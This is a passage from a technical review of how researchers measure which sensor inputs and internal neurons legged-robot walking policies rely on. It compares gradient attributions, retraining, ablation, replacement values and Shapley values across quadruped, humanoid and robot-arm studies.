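When Yu and colleagues include the gait phase in the calculation, it accounts for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any group of sensor readings. Its score peaks twice per stride, around when feet touch down or lift off. Yu and colleagues conclude that the phase signal regulates the timing of contacts, and report that the robot cannot learn a cyclic gait without it.

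The phase is a clock that advances by the same amount at every step, whatever the robot is doing. A policy could in principle follow this clock and ignore its sensors. Yu and colleagues tested this by recording a policy's joint targets for two strides and replaying them in a loop. The policies with feedback performed better than the replayed targets, so the sensor readings contribute to the gait.

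The phase's high score is probably due largely to the reward function, although the researchers do not make this connection. In trotting and bounding, matching a prescribed pattern of foot contacts accounts for 0.476 of a maximum reward of 1, while matching the desired velocity accounts for 0.170. The phase is the only input that directly indicates which part of the pattern is due.

*Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024) supports this interpretation. The researchers trained quadruped policies with the phase inputs, the phase-based rewards and a coupling term switched on or off, then ran 50 simulated robots per policy at a commanded speed of 1 metre a second. Policies that had both the phase inputs and the phase-based rewards used all four legs evenly. The others often settled into gaits on two or three legs, dragging a foot or holding it in the air. So the phase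 inputs did not produce a balanced gait unless the policy was also rewarded for following them.

The phase signal may also explain why foot contact ranks low. In a steady gait, each foot lands at about the same phase in every stride, so the phase signal already predicts the contacts. Yu and colleagues found that the two were correlated and offer the same explanation, adding that the policy has little need for contact sensing on their simple ground. In *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control* (2025), linear policies that adjust a fixed foot trajectory survived better and were more stable on simulated terrain when they received foot contacts or ground forces. The A1 ranking is therefore not a good reason to drop contact sensors from robots designed for rough terrain.

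### How the formula affects the ranking

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but the percentages do not, because taking absolute values, subtracting the average and clipping at zero each stop the scores from adding up to the change in the output. The 80% is therefore a share of the above-average scores, not of the motor commands.

The subtraction can separate inputs that contribute equally. Here is an invented example with two inputs and four control steps, where the average score is 1:

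| Input | Scores | Total | Scores after subtraction and clipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 |

Input B ends up with 100% of the importance and input A with none.

Clipping can also exaggerate the top input's lead. Suppose four inputs have constant scores of 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The top input has 50% of the total, but subtracting the average of 1 and setting negative results to zero raises its share to 83%. If the analyst adds four useless inputs with scores of zero, the average falls to 0.5 and the top input's share after clipping falls to 68%. The percentages depend on how many useless inputs the policy receives.

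Yu and colleagues say they subtract the average to make the saliency maps clearer. This is reasonable for a picture, but they also calculate the group percentages from the same clipped scores. Their ranking by maximum score is somewhat reassuring, because it puts the same groups on top and clipping cannot change the order of the maxima. But the maximum favours short peaks, as clipping does, so it would be better to repeat the ranking with a plain average.

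The all-zero reference input is another possible source of bias. The A1's knees cannot straighten fully, so a knee angle is always at least 0.92 radians from the reference. Hip roll ranges from −46 to 46 degrees, so it is never more than 0.80 radians away. If a target responds equally strongly to both angles, the knee always scores higher. Comparing front and rear knees is safer because they have the same range.

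Training penalizes the distance between joint targets and measured angles, which may further raise the joint positions' score. A network can reduce this penalty by copying each joint's measured angle into its target. For a knee at 1.5 radians, a perfect copy gives the knee angle an attribution of 1.5 radians, yet the target then exerts no pull on the joint. Yu and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but they could test for it by computing attributions for the torques or by training some policies without the penalty.

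Foot positions are a further complication because they can be calculated from the joint positions. Except in a few ambiguous postures, the three joint angles of a leg can also be calculated from the three coordinates of its foot, so a policy could use either group. The high rank of joint positions over twelve training runs shows that training reliably produces policies that rely on them, but not that the robot needs them in that form.

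### Training again with fewer inputs

To test the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained new policies with only the key inputs for each skill. They scored every policy on five measures, which for trotting and bounding were forward velocity, heading, body height, body orientation and joint torque. They divided each score by the corresponding score of the policy with all inputs and averaged the five ratios. They also trained policies with only the five low-ranked groups.

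| | Balance recovery | Trotting | Bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs, full policy | 64 | 66 | 66 |
| Number of inputs, key-input policy | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| Key inputs: overall performance | 94.7% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
| Key inputs: after a hit from a 10 kg box | 101.1% | 100.6% | 97.4% |
| Key inputs: on loose rubble | 96.8% | 101.3% | 96.1% |
| Low-ranked inputs: forward velocity | not applicable | 11.7% | 5.9% |
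| Low-ranked inputs: heading | not applicable | 57.3% | 57.3% |

The key-input policies also worked with sensor noise and with 10% changes in the robot's mass and joint stiffness. With the same inputs as for bounding, the robot learned two new gaits, pacing at 0.46 metres a second and galloping at 1.57 metres a second. So about a third of the inputs, or fewer, are enough for these skills in simulation.

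The overall percentages make differences look small. A trotting robot can do well on body height, orientation and torque while standing still. If the policy with low-ranked inputs matched the full policy on those three measures, its overall performance would be 74%, although it hardly moves. The heading measure gives 50% for walking in a random direction, so 57.3% is not far above chance. In balance recovery, the key-input policy took 1.84 seconds to stand up from its back, 24% longer than the full policy's 1.48 seconds, but this lowers the speed measure by only about 4% over a ten-second episode. The trotting result is still convincing, because overall performance could hardly reach 99.1% with a large loss on any of the five measures.

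A more serious problem is that the two kinds of policy were trained differently. The full policies began each training episode in a random pose. The key-input policies began in poses the researchers designed for each skill: five for balance recovery, six for trotting and four for bounding. Yu and colleagues recommend these poses because most random poses are unbalanced and the robot learns little from them. The key-input policies therefore had an advantage unrelated to their inputs.

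The supplement partly separates the two changes. It contains learning curves, averaged over five runs, for all inputs with random poses, key inputs with random poses, and key inputs with designed poses. Comparing the two random-pose curves isolates the effect of the inputs on training reward. But there is no curve for all inputs with designed poses, and the percentages in the table compare policies that differ in both inputs and poses. The poses do seem to matter, because the replayed motions of the key-input policies were usually more stable than those of the full policies, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to the designed poses. Full policies with the same starting poses might have performed better, which would lower the percentages.

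The test also covers only the top and bottom of the ranking. Nine groups can form 126 sets of four, and some of the untested sets might do as well as the key inputs. If most random sets worked, the engineer would have learned little from the ranking. Training policies with a few random sets of the same size would show whether they do.

### Inputs that suffice and inputs a policy uses

In balance recovery, Yu and colleagues found that a selected policy with only low-ranked inputs performed about as well as the others. It did not receive the gravity direction, which was the most important input while the full policy rolled the robot over, so it must have obtained information about the robot's orientation from other inputs, such as foot contacts and joint torques. But training succeeded much less often with only the low-ranked inputs. The gravity direction therefore makes the skill easier to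 learn but is not necessary for it.

The 99.1% result shows that joint positions, gravity direction, linear velocity and phase are enough for trotting. As with the retrained ANYmal and Cassie policies, it does not show which inputs the original policy used, because the retrained policy would perform the same even if the attributions were wrong about the original.

Failure after retraining is also ambiguous. The trotting policy with low-ranked inputs received foot positions, joint velocities and foot contacts, which indicate much about how the body is moving while a foot is on the ground. It may have failed because the information was missing or because the network did not learn to extract it. The second explanation is plausible because the low-ranked inputs were sufficient for balance recovery, yet training with them often failed.

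Yu and colleagues infer that a robot needs only the key inputs for balance recovery, because the other sensor groups correlate with them. But correlation is symmetric, so it could equally justify dropping a key input and keeping the readings that correlate with it. Yu and colleagues also say that the key inputs are usually less noisy. This is a better argument for joint positions and the gravity direction than for linear velocity, which a real robot has to estimate.

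They also suggest refining the ranking by multiplying each sensor's score by its noise as a fraction of its range. With the noise from their robustness tests, this fraction is 1.1% for a knee angle (0.02 radians out of 1.78) and 0.5% for a component of the gravity direction (0.01 out of 2). A high product means that noise in the reading disturbs the commands, which could be a reason to buy a better sensor or avoid that input. They give the formula but no revised ranking.

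Retraining is still the right test for an engineer who wants to build a cheaper robot, because the new robot will run a new policy anyway.

### The same formula on a humanoid

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, applied the same formula to Wukong-IV, a humanoid 1.4 metres tall. Its policy includes an encoder, a network that turns half a second of sensor readings into estimates of quantities the robot cannot measure directly. They ranked these estimates rather than the sensors. Body velocity accounted for 84.5% of the importance, followed by the ground heights around the feet. The researchers expected velocity to rank first because the training rewards the robot for following velocity commands.

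They then trained six variants of the policy, six times each, and tested them on the physical robot. The table shows the five variants in which the encoder also produces a summary of the readings with no assigned meaning. The last three columns give successes in 20 attempts.

| Estimated quantities | Final training reward | Velocity error in simulation (m/s) | Stairs | Slope | Metal bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
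| Velocity | 1347 | 0.223 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Velocity, ground heights | 1308 | 0.233 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Velocity, ground heights, body height | 1324 | 0.226 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Body height | 1332 | 0.389 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| None | 1313 | 0.434 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The evidence that velocity matters is strong. Without this input, the velocity error is much larger and the robot rarely climbs the stairs. The evidence for ranking ground heights second is weak, because adding them to velocity yields one more success in 20 trials on the stairs and one more on the slope. Wang and colleagues still recommend this combination for its overall robustness.

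The training rewards differ by less than 3%, and the variant with only body height has the second-highest reward in the table. Someone who compared the retrained policies only by reward would have concluded that the choice of estimates hardly matters.

All the variants receive the same sensor readings, so the policies without a velocity estimate had the raw information. They lacked a training signal that made the encoder calculate velocity. This is direct evidence that retraining measures what helps a policy learn, which can differ from the information it needs.

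### Later choices of sensors

Some of the original researchers have since used the ranking on hardware. In *Discovery of Skill Switching Criteria for Learning Agile Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), Yu, Acero and colleagues gave their policies the four key sensor groups, plus the phase for periodic gaits. With these policies, a physical A1 robot trotted, bounded, galloped and recovered from falls.

Linear velocity was the difficult input. The usual estimates are poor when the feet slip or the robot moves fast, so the researchers trained a separate network to estimate it from 66 numbers. These include the joint velocities, which the 2023 ranking places among the dispensable inputs, and readings from two earlier time steps, which had scored low in the history test. The complete controller therefore uses information that the policy alone can do without. Dropping joint velocities from the policy's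 inputs would not have saved a sensor anyway, because the motor encoders supply both joint velocities and joint positions. Galloping still failed occasionally on hardware, and the researchers list errors in the velocity estimate as one possible cause.

In *ManyQuadrupeds*, three other members of the 2023 team (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2023) trained one policy for 16 simulated quadrupeds weighing between 2 and 200 kilograms. Because some of the robots have 12 joints and others 16, the policy leaves out the top-ranked group altogether and receives no joint positions or joint velocities. It receives foot positions and foot contacts instead, both of which ranked low on the A1, along with the body's orientation and velocities, the policy's previous action and the state of an oscillator for each leg. The policy also worked on a physical Go1 and on a physical A1 carrying a 15-kilogram load,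 which is more than the robot's own weight.

This result is consistent with the ranking because the policy produces a different kind of output. It sets the amplitude and frequency of each leg's oscillator, and a geometric calculation converts the resulting foot positions into joint targets. Foot positions are a natural input for a network that shapes the paths of the feet, as joint angles are for one that outputs joint angles. A sensor ranking is therefore specific to the kind of output as well as to the robot.

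The gravity direction and angular velocity turn out to be replaceable on a humanoid. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 with and without these readings, which come from its inertial measurement unit (IMU). All the policies receive joint positions and joint velocities. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Inputs besides joint positions and velocities | Robots that stay up | Velocity error (m/s) |
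|---|---|---|
| IMU readings, previous action | 96.1% | 0.337 |
| Previous action | 90.4% | 0.387 |
| None | 89.1% | 0.441 |

Removing the IMU readings lowers survival by 5.7 percentage points and raises the velocity error by 15%. The physical robot still walked without them and recovered from pushes.

Bhatt and colleagues explain that the network can infer which way the body is leaning from the loads on its joints. Under the spring-like low-level law, the gap between a joint's previous target and its measured angle grows with the load on it, and the pattern of loads depends on how the feet press on the ground. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the IMU readings from the same inputs, and it was reasonably accurate with the previous action but much less so without it. The 2023 A1 policies did not receive their previous action, but they received joint torques, which contain similar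 information. The A1 policy that learned to stand up without the gravity direction may have inferred its orientation from these torques.

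## Removing inputs and neurons while the robot is walking

Since retraining cannot show what the original policy relied on, a more direct test is to replace one of that policy's inputs with a fixed or false value while the robot walks and see whether it falls. Researchers call this ablation and also apply it to neurons inside the network. Ablation results can differ from attributions because an attribution measures an input's influence on a single action, while staying upright depends on how the body responds to a long series of actions.

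### A pendulum that needs the smaller contribution

Consider a motor that balances a pendulum about a metre long upside down. Near the upright position,

angular acceleration = 9.8 × angle + u

where 9.8 × angle is the effect of gravity and u is the effect of the motor. The controller is

u = −20 × angle − 6 × angular velocity

Suppose the pendulum is 0.01 radians from upright and moving further away at 0.1 radians per second. The controller is linear, so gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference input agree. They give −0.2 for the angle and −0.6 for the velocity, so the velocity contributes three times as much to this command. But the pendulum needs the angle more:

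| Inputs the controller receives | Resulting angular acceleration | What the pendulum does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −10.2 × angle − 6 × velocity | Returns to upright within two seconds |
| Angle only | −10.2 × angle | Swings back and forth by up to 0.033 radians |
| Velocity only | 9.8 × angle − 6 × velocity | Falls, passing 0.5 radians after 2.4 seconds |

Gravity pushes the pendulum over in proportion to its angle, and only the controller's response to the angle can cancel that push. The response to velocity slows the fall but cannot stop it. The attributions describe only the controller, so they don't account for the gravity coefficient of 9.8, which is part of the pendulum's dynamics.

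Averaging the attributions over time helps in this case. Over the whole recovery, the absolute contributions add up to 0.31 for the angle and 0.18 for the velocity, so the angle ranks first. But this ratio of less than two to one does not show that the pendulum falls without the angle input and only sways without the velocity.

An input's closed-loop importance is the change in some outcome, such as the share of robots that stay upright, when an experimenter replaces that input for many control steps in a row. Unlike an attribution, it includes the effects of the body's dynamics. It also depends on the outcome measured, the situation and the replacement value.

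### A sideways push and a hip reflex

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) measured both attributions and closed-loop importance for the same walking policy. The simulated ANYmal receives 176 numbers every 20 milliseconds, 140 of them depth measurements of the ground beneath it. The policy directly outputs 12 joint torques.

The researchers pushed the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds, with a force of 3.5 times its weight, as its left front and right hind feet touched down. This push would give a free-floating body a sideways speed of about 2.7 metres a second, which is faster than the robot's forward speed of 2 metres a second. Nearly every robot recovered when pushed at this moment, but the recovery rate averaged over all moments of the stride was 54.1%.

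Only policies trained with both rough terrain and random pushes were this robust. Policies trained on rough terrain alone had an average recovery rate of 3.6%, and those trained on flat ground had a rate of 0%, with or without pushes. The pushes in training never exceeded 0.24 times body weight in any direction. Rush and colleagues therefore think the robot learned to recover mainly by losing its balance on stairs and slopes.

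The robot saves itself by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side, which widens its stance. To find what drives this reflex, the researchers calculated gradient times input for the torque at that leg's hip. Sideways velocity contributed strongly to the first burst of torque, and the roll signal (the sine of the roll angle) contributed later. They then repeated the push while holding one input, or one group of inputs, at a fixed value:

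| Input | Fixed value | Reported change in ordinary walking | Recovery after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 100% |
| Sideways velocity | 0 | More sideways drift | 0% |
| Joint angles | Average | | 0% |
| Roll rate | 0 | None visible | 12% |
| Roll signal | 0 | None visible | 55% |
| Depth measurements | Average | | 60% |
| Forward velocity command | 0 | Stops | 68% |
| Vertical velocity | 0 | None visible | 75% |
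| Forward velocity | 0 | Walks faster | 78% |
| Joint velocities | Average | | 79% |
| Pitch signal | 0 | None visible | 98% |
| Pitch rate | 0 | None visible | 99% |
| Vertical gravity component | −1 | More turning | 100% |
| Yaw rate | 0 | | 100% |
| Sideways or turning command | 0 | | 100% |

The two methods agree about sideways velocity, which drives the start of the reflex and is essential for recovery. They agree less about roll. Rush and colleagues identify the roll signal, not the roll rate, as the later driver of the hip torque, but removing the roll rate does far more damage. The attributions cover only one of the 12 torques, so a possible explanation is that the roll rate helps the robot through the other 11.

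Removing the roll rate or the roll signal has no visible effect on ordinary walking. An engineer who tested the policy only on flat, undisturbed ground would have concluded that neither was necessary.

The 0% for joint angles is hard to interpret. Rush and colleagues leave it out when they list the largest losses, and they don't report whether the robot can walk with its joint angles fixed. A policy that outputs torques has to hold the legs in position itself, so the robot may well fall even without a push. In that case, we could learn nothing about the reflex from the result.

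Depth is also a surprise, because the ground in this test is flat. One explanation is that the depth measurements also indicate the body's height above the ground, which no other input measures directly.

### Zero or the average

The researchers write that they replaced each input with its average, but their results table lists zero for most inputs. The robot's behaviour shows that the table is right. The forward command was a constant 2 metres a second in the push experiments, so replacing it with its average would have changed nothing. The robot stopped, so the value must have been zero. The researchers also assume a reading of zero when they explain why the robot sped up without its forward velocity. Only the joint angles, joint velocities and depth measurements were held at their averages. The vertical gravity component was set to −1, which is close to its average in ordinary walking.

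The choice hardly matters for sideways velocity, roll rate and roll, because all three average about zero when the robot walks straight ahead. The main results therefore still hold.

The choice of replacement value matters a great deal for forward velocity. Suppose part of a policy's forward thrust is 0.4 × (commanded velocity − measured velocity). When the robot moves steadily at a commanded 2 metres a second, this part is zero. If the experimenter fixes the reading at its average of 2, it stays at zero, and the policy stops correcting errors in speed. If the experimenter fixes the reading at zero, this part becomes 0.8 and stays there however fast the robot moves. Rush and colleagues report that the robot accelerates until it falls, and they attribute this to positive feedback. But a fixed reading cannot carry feedback, so the policy is instead left with a large constant error.

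The 78% recovery rate without forward velocity therefore reflects both the loss of information and the harm from a false reading. The 68% rate for the forward command has a different problem, because a robot commanded to stop is no longer performing the same task.

Replacing an input with its average can also give the policy a false reading. After the push, the robot slides quickly to one side while its sideways velocity input still reads zero, which contradicts the leg readings. The 0% recovery rate shows that this policy cannot compensate for the false reading. A policy trained without sideways velocity might have learned to infer it from the legs, much as Bhatt and colleagues' humanoid learned to manage without inertial readings.

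### Which neurons the reflex needs

The network contains a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries two lists of 128 numbers, the cell state and the hidden state, from one control step to the next. The cell state can hold information for a long time. The hidden state is shorter-lived, and its latest values also feed the output layer that produces the torques. Rush and colleagues removed neurons by holding each one at its average value over a normal stride.

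The robot still walked with every recurrent neuron held in this way, though at 1.6 metres a second instead of 2. Recovering from a push required much more of the network. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers again calculated gradient times input for the hip torque, this time for the neurons that feed the output layer. They selected the four whose contributions differed most between the recovery and a normal stride. Removing them cut the recovery rate from 100% to 42%. This is good evidence that a gradient can locate neurons that matter for the robot's behaviour, at least when they are one layer away from the torques.

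The method was less useful for the numbers that enter the LSTM from the previous step. The researchers compared removing neurons in the order of their gradient scores with removing them at random:

| Neurons | Harm from gradient-guided removal, compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, leaving the LSTM | Much greater |
| Cell state, entering the LSTM | Slightly greater |
| Hidden state, entering the LSTM | Less |

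Rush and colleagues point out that the neurons entering the LSTM have much lower gradient scores, so they contribute little to the hip torque. This explains why the ranking was not much better than chance, but not fully why gradient-guided removal did less harm than random removal in the last case. If that difference is more than noise, the neurons that contribute most to the hip torque are less important for balance than the others in their group.

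The researchers therefore searched for important cell neurons by random sampling, because there are about 95 billion ways to choose seven cell neurons out of 128, too many to test. They ran 400 simulated pushes, each with a different random set of eight neurons removed, then repeated this with 16 removed, then 24, and so on until none remained. For each neuron, they calculated how often the robot recovered in the trials without it. Recovery rates were clearly lower for seven neurons than for the rest, and removing just those seven cut recovery to 3%. Random or gradient-guided removal had to eliminate nearly all 128 cell neurons to reduce recovery as much.

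The gradient method had found only two of the seven neurons that the robot needed, though this is still better than chance. If it selected the five top-ranked cell neurons that Rush and colleagues plot, five neurons picked at random would include 0.27 of the seven on average.

According to the researchers, the other five do not drive this hip but still matter for stability. They may act through other joints. Another likely reason is that a cell neuron with little effect on the present torque can influence the torques at many later steps, and the gradient that Rush and colleagues calculated covers only the present step.

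The 42% and 3% results can't be compared directly because the two experiments removed different numbers of neurons from different parts of the network. Sampling also selected neurons by the same outcome that the final test measured, whereas the gradient method selected them by their effect on one torque. Sampling takes 16 rounds, or 6,400 simulated pushes, to remove all the neurons in a group eight at a time, while the gradient method needs a recording of only one push and one normal stride.

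### A humanoid that falls without its memory

Other recurrent policies cannot walk without their memory. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated Unitree G1 whose network has 3,609 recurrent states, labeled from a map of the fly's nervous system. The robot completed 19 of 21 combinations of terrain and speed. When the researchers reset the recurrent states to zero before every control step, it completed none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

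This looks like the opposite of the ANYmal result, but the experiments used different replacement values. It is also unclear how much of the humanoid's failure comes from the loss of information about the past. At each step, a state moves only part of the way from its old value towards a new one:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × target

where α lies between 0.15 and 0.71, depending on the state, and the target depends on the current inputs and the other states. If the old state is always zero, the new state reaches only 15% to 71% of its target. A constant target of 1 would normally bring the state to 1, but with resets and an α of 0.2 the state never exceeds 0.2. Resetting therefore weakens the signals that produce the joint targets, even if the old states hold no useful information. Holding the states at their averages, as Rush and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

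Continuing to walk without recurrent neurons is not in itself a sign of a fragile policy. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set recurrent states to zero and found that their fragile policies kept walking, which they took as a sign that those policies relied more on their sensors and less on memory. But the robust policy in the 2024 study also walked without its recurrent neurons.

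Guan and colleagues also measured how much a replacement changes a single action. They took 252 states from the recordings, replaced one input or internal state in each, and compared the actions without letting the robot move. Setting the recurrent states to zero typically shifted the most affected joint target by 0.61 radians. Setting all 82 body readings and commands to zero shifted it by 0.38 radians. Replacing the depth image did not change the action, and the part of the network that processes depth output exactly zero at all 37,785 control steps of the normal runs.

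If replacing an input never changes the action in any state the robot visits, the robot will follow the same path with or without that input. A large change in the action is less informative about walking, because later actions may cancel its effect. Replacing the depth input never changed the action, so that input is irrelevant to this policy's walking in these tests, where the depth image was constant anyway. A zero gradient would be weaker evidence, because the network might only be saturated.

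### How false should the replacement be?

No replacement value simply deletes an input. The network always receives some number, and the result depends on how that number fits with the others. A study of camera-guided robot arms provides the clearest measurements. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, trained policies with and without depth images. They then tested the policies that had depth by replacing it in two ways: with a blank image, in which every pixel has the same typical depth, and with a depth image from a different scene. These are the success rates, calculated from the differences they report for their simplest image network:

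| Policy | Picking up a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without depth | 47.9% | 43.9% |
| Trained with depth, correct image | 56.1% | 61.0% |
| Trained with depth, image from another scene | 46.9% | 47.2% |
| Trained with depth, blank image | 13.0% | 12.6% |

The policy does about as well as one trained without depth when it is given depth from another scene, but far worse when it is given a blank image. The blank image contains no false information about where the cube is, but nothing like it appeared in training. With two other image networks, the blank image is still the worse replacement, but by a smaller margin.

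Rasool and colleagues define the benefit of depth images as the improvement over a policy trained without them, and reliance as the loss when the images are blanked in a policy trained with them. For picking up a cube, the benefit is 8.2 percentage points and the reliance is 43.1. Retraining experiments like those of Yu and colleagues measure benefit, while removing an input from a trained policy measures reliance. A trained policy can therefore depend heavily on a sensor even if a policy trained without that sensor would perform almost as well.

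*Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) reports a different order for a humanoid that walks over obstacles using a map of the terrain. The trained policy completed 94.0% of the courses with the correct map, 83.1% when the map was 200 milliseconds late, 69.2% with every value in the map set to zero, and 58.1% with the values shuffled between positions. The researchers conclude that wrong terrain information is worse than none.

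The arm results suggest another explanation, which is that the replacement less like the training data does more harm in both experiments, whether it consists of constants or of real measurements in the wrong places. A depth image from another scene is intact, whereas shuffling the values within a height map produces heights unlike any terrain. A map of zeros may resemble flat ground, which is familiar from training.

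In another test in the humanoid study, shifting the map also shifted the place where the robot lifted its foot. This result is more informative than a fall, which only shows that something went wrong, because a specific change in the input produced the matching change in behaviour. It is strong evidence that the policy uses the positions of obstacles in the map.

Shuffling a joint or body reading over time keeps its usual range of values, but has the weakness of breaking its relations with the other readings. For example, a knee might appear to jump between angles while its measured velocity is zero. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that detect abnormal inputs, includes both zeroed and shuffled readings among its simulated faults.

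Researchers who remove components from language models also have to choose a replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network's internal signals. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a selected set of components and replaced all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes choosing the constant that reduces the network's performance least. For a walking robot, this would mean trying several fixed values of forward velocity and reporting the highest recovery rate. The remaining loss could not then be due to a bad choice of constant, though it would still include the harm from using any constant.

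### Shuffling the outputs of two encoders

Shuffling works better for a whole block of internal signals, because it preserves the relations within the block. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) used it in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* on policies that make robots imitate recorded movements of people and dogs. Two encoders summarise the recent part of the recording. One uses wavelets and is designed to capture rhythmic patterns, and the other captures everything else. The policy also receives the latest frame of the recording directly.

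The researchers simulated 1,000 robots at once, each imitating a different part of the recordings. At every control step, they exchanged one encoder's outputs between the robots, so that each policy received a realistic summary of the wrong movement. They did this for each encoder separately and for both together:

| Shuffled encoder | Humanoid: joint error (rad) | Humanoid: survival | Quadruped: joint error (rad) | Quadruped: survival |
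|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2035 | 99.5% | 0.1047 | 89.5% |
| Rhythmic | 0.2036 | 99.5% | 0.1466 | 94.9% |
| Other | 0.2225 | 97.6% | 0.1087 | 98.5% |
| Both | 0.2224 | 97.5% | 0.1526 | 99.5% |

The humanoid's joint error does not depend on the rhythmic encoder, while the quadruped's depends mostly on it. Heyrman and colleagues suggest that the dog recordings suit the rhythmic encoder because they are repetitive and contain few measurements, whereas the human recordings describe the whole pose.

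Retraining would have led to a different conclusion about the humanoid. Policies trained with only the rhythmic encoder had a joint error of 0.2209 radians, close to the 0.2151 for policies trained with both encoders. The policy with both did not use the rhythmic encoder, even though that encoder can support the task almost alone. This is direct evidence that an input can be sufficient for a task without the trained policy using it.

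Shuffling both encoders raised the quadruped's joint error by 46%, but surprisingly, the robot fell much less often. Heyrman and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps a robot that follows the recording less closely also attempts fewer of its risky movements. Whatever the cause, the encoder outputs help the robot imitate the recording but make it more likely to fall, so the value and even the sign of their importance depend on which outcome is measured.

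The experiment used one trained policy for each robot, and this quadruped policy fell more often than most. Five policies of the same design had an average survival rate of 97.2%. The increase in survival may therefore be specific to one training run. Shuffling at every step also makes the encoder's signal jump 50 times a second, which a real recording would never do. Swapping the outputs once and then letting each robot follow the wrong recording would avoid these jumps.

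### Measuring the effect on task success

Removing an input for a whole trial does not show when the robot needed it. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure when each input matters to a simulated robot arm that receives two camera images, its joint state and a written instruction. They divide a successful run into three to six phases and treat each type of input in each phase as a block. They then rerun the task from the start with some blocks replaced by average values and record whether the arm succeeds. Because the arm moves differently after a replacement, the simulator produces new camera images and joint readings at each step. Each block's score is its Shapley value, with task success as the outcome.

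In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed at least once between phases. Kim and Park also ranked the blocks by how much replacing them changed the immediate action. They then replaced the top-ranked blocks and scored each ranking by the resulting loss of success, with higher scores being better. The ranking by task success scored 0.810, the one by immediate action 0.670, and a random one 0.278. Immediate effects are therefore a useful guide but not the best one, though the comparison somewhat favours the task-success ranking because Kim and Park built it from the same outcome they used to test it.

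Replacing one block at a time did nearly as well in this test, scoring 0.780. But this method can make two blocks both look unimportant, because a later input can compensate for an earlier one. Among pairs of blocks that seemed to overlap, the later block's average contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. The arm also often succeeded without returning to its original path, so a change in motion is a poor substitute for measuring success.

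The rankings were reasonably stable when the researchers used grey images, blurring or noise instead of averages, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. The main drawback is the number of runs. Five phases and four types of input make 20 blocks, and the 128 random orders that Kim and Park used require 2,688 runs for one task. This matters less for walking because a simulator that trains thousands of robots in parallel could complete them all in one batch. An experimenter could replace the joint readings only while a foot is in the air, or the roll rate only in the first half-second after a push, and count how many robots stay up.

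## Other ways to find out what a walking policy uses

Kim and Park scored a robot arm's inputs with Shapley values, which require no gradients. Researchers also copy policies into simpler controllers, read the weights that some networks give to parts of their input, and test which physical quantities they can decode from a network's internal signals. Each method measures something different:

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
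|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Each input's share of a change in the output | The network's gradients and a reference input |
| Shapley values | The average effect of adding an input to the others | Many evaluations and a rule for missing inputs |
| Readable substitute | Which inputs a simpler copy uses to predict the actions | A recording and a newly fitted model |
| Attention weights | How heavily one layer weights each part of its input | A network with an attention layer |
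| Linear probes | Which quantities a linear formula can recover from a layer | A recording with the true values |

### Shapley values

An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order of adding the inputs. With two inputs, c and p, and v for the output when only the listed inputs are known, the score of c is

½ [v(c) − v(none)] + ½ [v(c, p) − v(p)]

In an earlier example, a policy raised a foot by an extra 10 × max(c, p) centimetres, where the collision trace c was 1.0 and the body pitch p was 0.9. Setting unknown inputs to zero gives:

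| Order | Effect of collision (cm) | Effect of pitch (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision first | 10 | 0 |
| Pitch first | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Integrated gradients attributed all 10 centimetres to the collision, because c is larger than p everywhere on the straight line from zero. The Shapley values show that pitch could almost replace the collision trace. The two methods agree exactly for a linear policy if they use the same reference input. For the saturated output tanh(3a + b) from an earlier example, Shapley values assign 0.77 to a and 0.23 to b, while integrated gradients assigns 0.86 to a and 0.14 to b.

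Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the change in the output between the reference input and the actual input. They also suit on-or-off foot contacts, because each input takes either its actual value or its reference value, never an intermediate value such as a contact of 0.4.

The main drawback of Shapley values is the number of input subsets to evaluate. Yu and colleagues' quadruped policy has 64 inputs, which form about 18 quintillion subsets. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, suggest scoring groups of inputs instead. Yu and colleagues' nine groups have only 512 subsets, and a single evaluation of the network gives all 12 joint targets. With one reference input, exact Shapley values for the groups therefore take 512 evaluations per control step, compared with 300 gradient calculations for the integrated gradients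 that Yu and colleagues used. This is practical and takes far less computation than the 511 training runs they wanted to avoid.

### What to put in place of a missing sensor

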